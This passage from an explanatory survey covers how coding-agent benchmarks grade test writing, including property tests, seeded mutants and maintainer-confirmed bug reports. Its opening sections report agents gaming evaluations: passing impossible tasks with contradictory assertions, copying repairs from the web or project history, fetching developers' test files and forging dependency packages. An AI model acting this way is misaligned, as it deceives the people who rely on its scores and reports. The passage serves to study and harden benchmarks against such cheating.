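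GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory assertions. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short, self-contained programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of those with a changed value. Depending on the wording of the prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory assertions ranged from 92% down to 1%, and the strictest prompt gave the lowest rate. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but agents then also did worse on the original tasks.

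Some passes in the changed-value variant may be honest mistakes, since an agent can take a test as clarifying a vague issue. That explanation doesn't apply to passes on contradictory assertions. *ImpossibleBench* provides indirect evidence about test writing, because its tasks lead agents to fit a program to a wrong constant in a test, whereas an agent that earns a trivial pass fits the test to a program's output. The results still show agents using an available answer that contradicts the specification.

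In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs by newer models on five benchmarks. They used language models to judge whether each pass was legitimate. Two of the researchers also labeled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31.

The table shows the rate of confirmed deliberate exploitation on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer repair tasks from public projects. Each model's rate covers only the tasks it passed, so the tasks differ between models. Claude Fable 5's rate was 73% on the tasks it passed and 67% on the 36 tasks counted for Claude Fable 5.1.

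| Model | Tasks with confirmed exploitation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The runs differed in whether agents could access the internet or the project history, so these figures are not a ranking of the models' honesty. They do show that an audit of one model is weak evidence about another.

One of the confirmed cases comes from SWE Atlas TW, a test-writing benchmark. The agent fetched the developers' version of the test file it was supposed to write, and the expected values from that file then appeared in its submission. The agent could get these values without using the specification or running the fixed version.

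### Later fixes in SWE-Bench Pro's project history

Most software projects use Git, a program that records every change to the code. A benchmark built from old bugs gives the agent the project as it stood before a repair, but the copy's Git history may still contain later changes, including the repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that this leak occurred first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro.

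The same repairs are also on the public web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent had found the repair on the web, and in 9% it had taken the repair from the project history. Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again.

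| Model and benchmark | Open access | Restricted access | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | −9.1 |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | −0.3 |

Part of the loss may come from legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model had the largest drop.

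Copying was much more common than these losses suggest. The auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful SWE-Bench Pro runs had retrieved the repair, or about 55 of its 87 points. Yet the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of the copied tasks without the repair. Dan and colleagues found the same pattern in a frontier model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Agents evidently copy even on tasks they could solve themselves, unlike the invented agents in the earlier tally, which copied only when stuck. The share of copied passes can therefore greatly overstate how much copying raised the score.

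Closing one route often leaves another open. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes web search and project history as two ways to reach the same fix, so blocking only one is not enough. In one repair to SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues removed a fix from the history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The original shortcut no longer worked, but one of seven new attempts found the copy. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports a leak even closer to PBT-Bench's backups, in which models copied the required code from leftover build files and a second source directory.

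### Public releases and network access

PBT-Bench avoids part of this problem because the researchers created its bugs themselves. Apart from the few that match real defects, these bugs have no public report or fix for an agent to look up. But every unmodified copy of the library contains the correct code, and the prompts give the library's name and version.

The main runs almost certainly had internet access, although the paper does not say so directly. It describes a network block only for the later Claude Code runs, and it notes that Baseline agents could install Hypothesis during a run, which normally requires a download from Python's public package index. That index also distributes Python libraries like those in the benchmark.

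How often agents used this access is unknown, because the published search of the logs covered only backup files. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 runs when the network was open. The rate may differ on PBT-Bench, which used different models and a different task. Jing and colleagues have released all 4,800 work logs, so other researchers could search them for downloads of the original libraries.

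For the Claude Code runs, Jing and colleagues removed the patch files before the agent started. This matters because a patch lists both the old and the new lines. The team also blocked all connections except the one to the model and checked the block separately for each problem.

PBT-Bench also uses two containers, which are isolated environments with their own files. The agent works in one that holds the buggy library. After the agent finishes, the harness creates a second container, where it reverses the patches and scores the tests. This separation keeps the scoring versions away from the agent and prevents changes in the agent's container from affecting the score. It could not prevent the backup leak, because applying the patches in the agent's container created the backups there. Building the buggy library elsewhere and copying in only the files the agent needs would have prevented the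 leak.

Dan and colleagues likewise regrade each repair in a clean container, after finding that some agents had passed by forging software packages their projects depended on. With network access also blocked, Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of their 642 revised tasks, so the strongest agents no longer need to look up these repairs. The agents may still remember some of the repairs, since the repairs are older than the models.

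### Memorised libraries

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) separates leaks during a run from contamination, where a model has already learned the answer from its training data. Isolating the workspace does not prevent contamination. A model that has seen a popular library's source code many times may recall a function's output and also recognize an injected bug, because one line differs from the version it was trained on.

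Jing and colleagues put a canary string, a distinctive identifier, in every problem file so that language model developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. If developers cooperate, this keeps out the benchmark's bugs and reference solutions, but not the original libraries, which are public and useful for training.

Jing and colleagues also recommend refreshing the problems periodically. But injecting new bugs into an old library doesn't rule out memorization, because the model may still remember the correct code. The recently fixed bugs that TestExplora plans to add don't have this problem, but PBT-Bench would need libraries, or at least functions, newer than the models it tests.

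An evaluator could also change a library and its documentation together, so that the correct output differs from the public version's. If the sorting program's documentation specified descending order, for example, the correct output for [3, 1, 3] would be [3, 3, 1]. An agent that relied on its memory of the public version would assert [1, 3, 3], and its test would fail on the fixed version.

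## Scoring property tests with seeded faults and with maintainers' verdicts

Fail-to-pass scoring needs a fixed version for every bug, so there is always a correct output that an agent might copy from a leftover file, a download or memory. Two other designs don't depend on a single pair of buggy and fixed versions. In one, researchers seed a working program with many faults and count how many a test catches. In the other, an agent tests released software, and the maintainers decide whether the failures are real bugs.

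### Validity, soundness and property coverage

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) developed the first approach for property tests. They gave language models the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries, one function at a time, had them write Hypothesis tests, and graded the tests on three measures.

- A test is *valid* if it runs without errors other than failed assertions. One test for Python's `timedelta`, which represents a length of time, was invalid because its generator produced more days than the type can hold.
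- A test is *sound* if it asserts only what the specification requires. In practice, a test counted as sound if none of 1,000 runs ended in a failed assertion.
- *Property coverage* is the share of documented properties whose violation the tests can detect.

A model wrote an unsound test for NumPy's `cumsum` function, which computes running totals. The test asserted that the output always has the same shape as the input. According to the documentation, this is guaranteed only when the input is one-dimensional or the caller specifies an axis. For the two-dimensional input `[[0]]` with no axis specified, NumPy correctly returns the one-dimensional `[0]`, so the assertion fails.

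The practical version of soundness treats the library as correct. If a correct property exposed a real bug in NumPy, the test would count as unsound, while a test that asserted the buggy output would count as sound. Vikram and colleagues assume that a wrong property is more likely than a library bug, an assumption that would be riskier for newer or less widely used code. They compared the measure with the labels of raters who read the documentation and considered 173 of 219 assertions sound. Every test that the measure classed as unsound contained an assertion that the raters also rejected, so the measure's precision was 100%. It caught 97% of the tests that the raters considered unsound, missing one, apparently out of 35, because none of the 1,000 runs reached the edge case where the assertion was false.

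Property coverage requires faults. GPT-4 extracted five properties from each function's documentation, 200 in all, and wrote five *property mutants* for each. A property mutant calls the real function and then changes its output. If F is the original function and m is the change, the mutant is

M(x) = m(F(x)), with m chosen so that φ(x, M(x)) is false for every x.

A property counts as covered if at least one valid and sound test fails on at least one of its mutants.

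### A sound test that catches nothing

Take the corrected quicksort and its two properties, that the output is in order and that it contains the same elements the same number of times. Each property gets one mutant:

```python
def reversed_output(items):
    return quicksort(items)[::-1]

def without_repeats(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(quicksort(items)))
```

The first returns the sorted list backwards, and the second drops repeated values, as the buggy quicksort did. Now consider this test:

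```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_length(items):
    assert len(quicksort(items)) >= 0
```

No list has a negative length, so the test passes on any program that returns a list. The test is valid and sound, but it catches neither mutant. Its property is vacuous, meaning no plausible error could violate it. A generator can also make a good property vacuous. If it produces only lists with at most one element, the output is always in order.

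| What the test asserts | Reversed output | Without repeats | Property coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length is at least zero | passes | passes | 0% |
| In order, for lists of at most one element | passes | passes | 0% |
| In order | fails | passes | 50% |
| Same elements, same number of times | passes | fails | 50% |
| In order, with the same elements | fails | fails | 100% |
| `quicksort([3, 1, 3]) == [1, 3, 3]`, with the generated input unused | fails | fails | 100% |

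All six tests are sound, and the last one gets full marks even though it contains a hard-coded expected value. A property mutant is supposed to break its property on every or nearly every input, so one input is enough to expose it. Property coverage therefore identifies vacuous tests but doesn't distinguish a constant from a general rule. In Vikram and colleagues' experiment, the models could copy outputs only from memory, since they were given the documentation but could not run the library.

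A test can also catch a mutant without checking the property that the mutant breaks. One of the published mutants reverses the output of `cumsum` to violate the property that running totals never decrease. A test that compares the last total with the sum of all elements would usually catch this mutant without checking whether the totals decrease. The property itself can fail when the input includes negative numbers, because the running totals of [1, −1] are [1, 0]. Others among the 200 properties may not hold in general either.

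The best results came from having GPT-4 list the properties first and then write a test for each. Of the resulting test functions, 54.6% were valid and 41.7% were both valid and sound, so it took about 2.4 attempts to get a usable test. With five attempts per function, GPT-4's tests covered 41 of the 200 properties (20.5%). Claude 3 Opus covered 13% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12%. The usable tests caught 44% to 80% of the mutants they ran against, depending on the model and prompt. Many properties therefore remained uncovered because the tests crashed or asserted something false.

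These models are long out of date, but weak properties are still a concern. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a "superficiality gap" in property tests written by language models, because the tests are often syntactically correct but undemanding. Their system repeatedly tries to strengthen each property, and its tests found 45 previously unknown bugs in Python libraries.

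### SWE-Mutation

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses seeded faults to grade test suites for whole projects. It has 2,636 mutants for 800 tasks. Of these tasks, 500 are the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 300 cover nine other languages. An agent either writes a test suite from scratch or improves an incomplete one.

The mutants change the source code instead of just the output. Claude Sonnet 4 creates them by adding errors to the reference fix, similar to those that models commonly make in repairs. It may edit only the files that the fix changed. Each mutant must compile and fail at least one of the developers' fail-to-pass tests. The model then writes ten test suites for the task, and the benchmark keeps the mutants that escape the most suites, provided they escape more than three.

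Sun and colleagues report the fail-to-pass rate for complete suites, which they call the verified reproduction rate, and the detection rate, which is the share of mutants on which a suite fails. They also used fixed rules to make mutants for comparison. The table shows results for Python suites written from scratch with Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple agent that works through shell commands.

| Model | Fail-to-pass rate | Benchmark's mutants detected | Rule-based mutants detected |
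|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.80% | 63.70% | 75.43% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.60% | 42.59% | 74.12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.20% | 36.15% | 72.92% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.00% | 25.61% | 55.55% |

Six of the seven models tested detected between 72% and 76% of the rule-based mutants, so these mutants barely distinguish between them. The average across all seven models was 71.04% on the rule-based mutants but 39.81% on the benchmark's own, where the models also differed more. Part of the drop comes from the selection step, which removes mutants that model-written tests catch easily. Having DeepSeek or Qwen write the mutants instead of Claude changed detection rates by at most 1.5 points.

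The detection rates are much higher than the fail-to-pass rates, but part of the gap may come from bad tests. Sun and colleagues count a mutant as detected if the suite fails on it, even if the suite also fails on the reference fix. A suite asserting that `quicksort([3, 1, 3])` returns [7] would therefore "detect" every mutant. Vikram and colleagues avoid this by running only sound tests on their mutants. The same restriction would make SWE-Mutation's detection rates easier to interpret.

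The agent's tools also affect the two scores differently. With Claude Code, which has special file-editing tools, DeepSeek-V3.1's fail-to-pass rate doubled to 20.40%, but its detection rate rose only to 39.09%. Sun and colleagues attribute the fail-to-pass gain to fewer formatting errors in long files and conclude that catching subtle faults depends mainly on the model.

Mutants, like the wrong fixes used on the SymPy tests, measure how strict a test is, so a suite full of constants copied from the reference fix could score very well. Seeding faults requires a working program, and a test writer can copy that program's output unless the benchmark hides it.

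### Hunting for bugs in released packages

If nobody has fixed a bug, there is no correct version of the code to copy expected outputs from. A test that copies the current output will pass, so the agent has nothing to report. For *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent for this situation by writing a long prompt for Claude Code.

The agent first determines whether its target is a module, a file or a function, then reads the code and documentation. It proposes properties, which the prompt requires it to support with evidence from docstrings, comments or the way other code uses the function. It writes Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties, runs them and examines the results. If it considers a failure genuine, it writes a bug report with a short script that reproduces the problem.

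For a failing test, the agent checks whether the failure is reproducible, whether a real caller could supply the input, and whether the code claims to have the property. If the failure is a false alarm, the agent revises the test. For a passing test, it checks whether the test is trivial. The prompt tells the agent to reject tests that use only trivial inputs, don't verify the claimed property, or exercise a wrapper that doesn't contain the real logic. The first two vacuous quicksort tests in the table above should fail this check.

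The model makes this judgment about its own work, and Maaz and colleagues do not measure how often it is right. Weak properties can be hard to recognize. Even the prompt's list of valuable properties includes `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`, the set comparison that misses the quicksort bug. A weak test makes the agent miss a bug but doesn't produce a false report.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It wrote 984 bug reports, which cost $5,474 in all. The model then scored the reports, and the researchers drew a random sample of 50 from the top 80%. They judged 28 of these (56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%) to be valid bugs and 16 (32%) to be both valid and worth reporting. The 56% does not apply directly to all 984 reports, because the sample excluded the lowest-scoring fifth.

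It is also the researchers' own verdict. Two of them judged each report independently, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). They resolved their differences by discussion, but neither was necessarily an expert on the package. Under a revised scoring guide, 21 reports received full marks, and 18 of those were valid.

Maaz and colleagues sent five of the most interesting bugs to maintainers, who merged patches for three. One was in a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, whose values are always positive. For very large means, the function sometimes returned negative numbers. Because the output is random, a test could hardly have specified it in advance, but checking that no sample was negative was enough to expose the bug.

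In another case, the agent checked that Easter always falls on a Sunday. In its Julian setting, the `easter` function in python-dateutil returned 19 April for the year 2480, which is a Friday in Python. The maintainers replied that the behavior was intended, because the function gives the date in the Julian calendar while Python computes weekdays in the modern one. The function's specification didn't include the agent's property, even though it seemed obvious.

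### Verdicts from maintainers

Naziri and colleagues relied much more on maintainers in October 2026. They ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on their ten programs and read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. These were the outcomes of their 180 reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of a bug that others had reported | 44 |
| New bug, confirmed and fixed | 23 |
| New bug, confirmed and awaiting a fix | 42 |
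| Rejected | 3 |
| No decision yet | 68 |

Excluding duplicates, maintainers confirmed 65 bugs and rejected three, with 68 reports still open. The 96% confirmation rate among decided reports doesn't measure how often the agent's failing tests were right, because a model had discarded many failures before the researchers chose which to report. Only nine of the 30 unfiltered failures mentioned earlier revealed real faults.

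The duplicates are also evidence that the agent finds real bugs, if it didn't remember the earlier reports. The agent therefore had no access to the internet or the project's history. If someone had reported a bug before Opus 5's training cutoff in May 2026, the researchers repeated the search with Claude Opus 4.8, whose cutoff was in January. They counted the bug only if the older model also found it and the report came after January.

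The agent tested the text-replacement function in ArangoDB, a database, by comparing its output with that of Python's `str.replace`. Given an empty string, ArangoDB returned a null value and a warning instead of an empty string. The developers merged a fix the next day. The agent got the expected output from an independent implementation rather than copying it from a corrected version of ArangoDB.

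Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The other 156 produced wrong results, which a test can detect only if it specifies something about the correct result. The agent's property tests rarely relied on hard-coded values for this; 0.8% mainly checked a value stated in the documentation, while 47.5% checked a general condition on a single output.

Naziri and colleagues also recommend evaluating an agent's reports along with its final tests. In one PyTorch session, the agent reported a failure for a function called with no dimensions, then left such calls out of the final test. An evaluator who ran only that test would have missed the bug. The `assume` lines in PBT-Bench similarly kept otherwise correct properties from detecting bugs.

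### Counting the bugs that agents miss

Maintainers can judge whether reported bugs are real, which makes it possible to estimate precision, the share of reports that are right. Calculating recall, the share of all bugs that were found, also requires the total number of bugs in the program, which no one knows. Jing and colleagues can calculate recall for PBT-Bench because they injected the 365 bugs themselves.

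Running a second tool on the same program can reveal bugs that the first one missed, but not how many bugs both missed. Naziri and colleagues compared the agent with MetaMut, a fuzzer, or tool that generates large numbers of inputs to provoke crashes. MetaMut found 23 crashes in the compilers GCC and Clang, and the agent found four, with none in common. The comparison favors MetaMut because the agent was looking for wrong results in a sample of 30 features per compiler.

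Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, instead use bugs that were later fixed as a reference set. They collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents examined the old versions and described the bugs they found, without having to write tests. A language model then matched the descriptions to the reference bugs.

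The highest recall in a single run so far is 20.8%, by GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 15.9% per run, but five of its runs combined reached 26.7%. Recall depended mainly on how many bugs an agent reported, with a correlation of 0.94.

With the researchers' own method, in which agents examine a few files at a time, none of the ten models had a precision above 8.1%, mostly because the reference set is incomplete. A panel of models judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be real bugs. The researchers graded 180 findings and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict. Agents and maintainers also concentrate on different problems. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons accounted for 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes, while a missing case for a supported kind of input accounted for 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the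 fixes. Recall on PROBE therefore measures how well an agent finds the bugs that maintainers chose to fix, which are only some of the program's bugs.

Paina and colleagues also tested Maaz and colleagues' property-testing agent on the ten Python projects, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent found 0.9% of the reference bugs, while Paina and colleagues' own method found 6.1% with the same model. The agent is designed to report only a few well-supported bugs, and at medium effort it reported 97. If each had matched a different one of the 1,544 Python reference bugs, its recall would still have been only 6.3%. Its precision was 15.5%, more than twice that of the other method.

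Using repaired bugs as the reference set also means that models may have access to the fixed code. Paina and colleagues removed the project history and blocked network access, but the repairs were public, and some may be in the models' training data. If models had memorized repairs, they should find bugs fixed before their training cutoff more often than bugs fixed later. The researchers found no such pattern, but the check cannot rule out memorization for three models without a published cutoff.

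### What property tests and example tests catch

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) used seeded faults to compare property tests with ordinary unit tests in 40 projects. The fiftyfold advantage mentioned earlier comes from comparing the average number of mutants that each kind of test caught. One property test runs on many inputs, so the figure doesn't mean that it is 50 times better per input or per hour of a programmer's work. But many inputs were often unnecessary, since the first 20 were enough to catch 76% of the mutants that the property tests found.

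The most effective property tests in the study looked for exceptions, checked types or checked whether a collection contained an element. They caught over 19 times as many mutants as other kinds. These checks can be quite loose. For example, testing that quicksort returns a list would not reveal the missing duplicates. If many of the mutants crashed or returned the wrong type, that may partly explain the tests' success. Most of the bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported were wrong results, which such checks would often miss.

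Properties can also expose errors in programs that passed example tests. *From Prompts to Properties*, a 2025 study of the older models StarCoder and CodeLlama, found that 18–23% of the generated solutions failed the property tests outright. But the extracted properties omitted 9–13% of the constraints, so a program could pass because the relevant check was missing.

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with newer models on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP+. Their method, X-PBT, has language models write property tests for programs that already pass the unit tests. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of programs by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at least one property test. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed a private set of tests still failed a property test. Changing which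 model wrote the properties did not explain the results.

Holloway and colleagues conclude that example tests and property tests often catch different errors. Their percentages cover only errors that the properties caught and the examples missed. The quicksort bug illustrates the reverse, because the example [3, 1, 3] exposes it but the property that compares sets misses it.

Example tests also require someone to predict each output correctly. In *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having one model write a program and another write property tests from the problem description. Test failures then guide revisions to the program. According to Maaz and colleagues, this worked better than revising programs with example tests.

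In a manual check, Holloway and colleagues found that 26% of the property-test failures exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. A constant copied from one of those solutions would be wrong for any input that triggers its bug.
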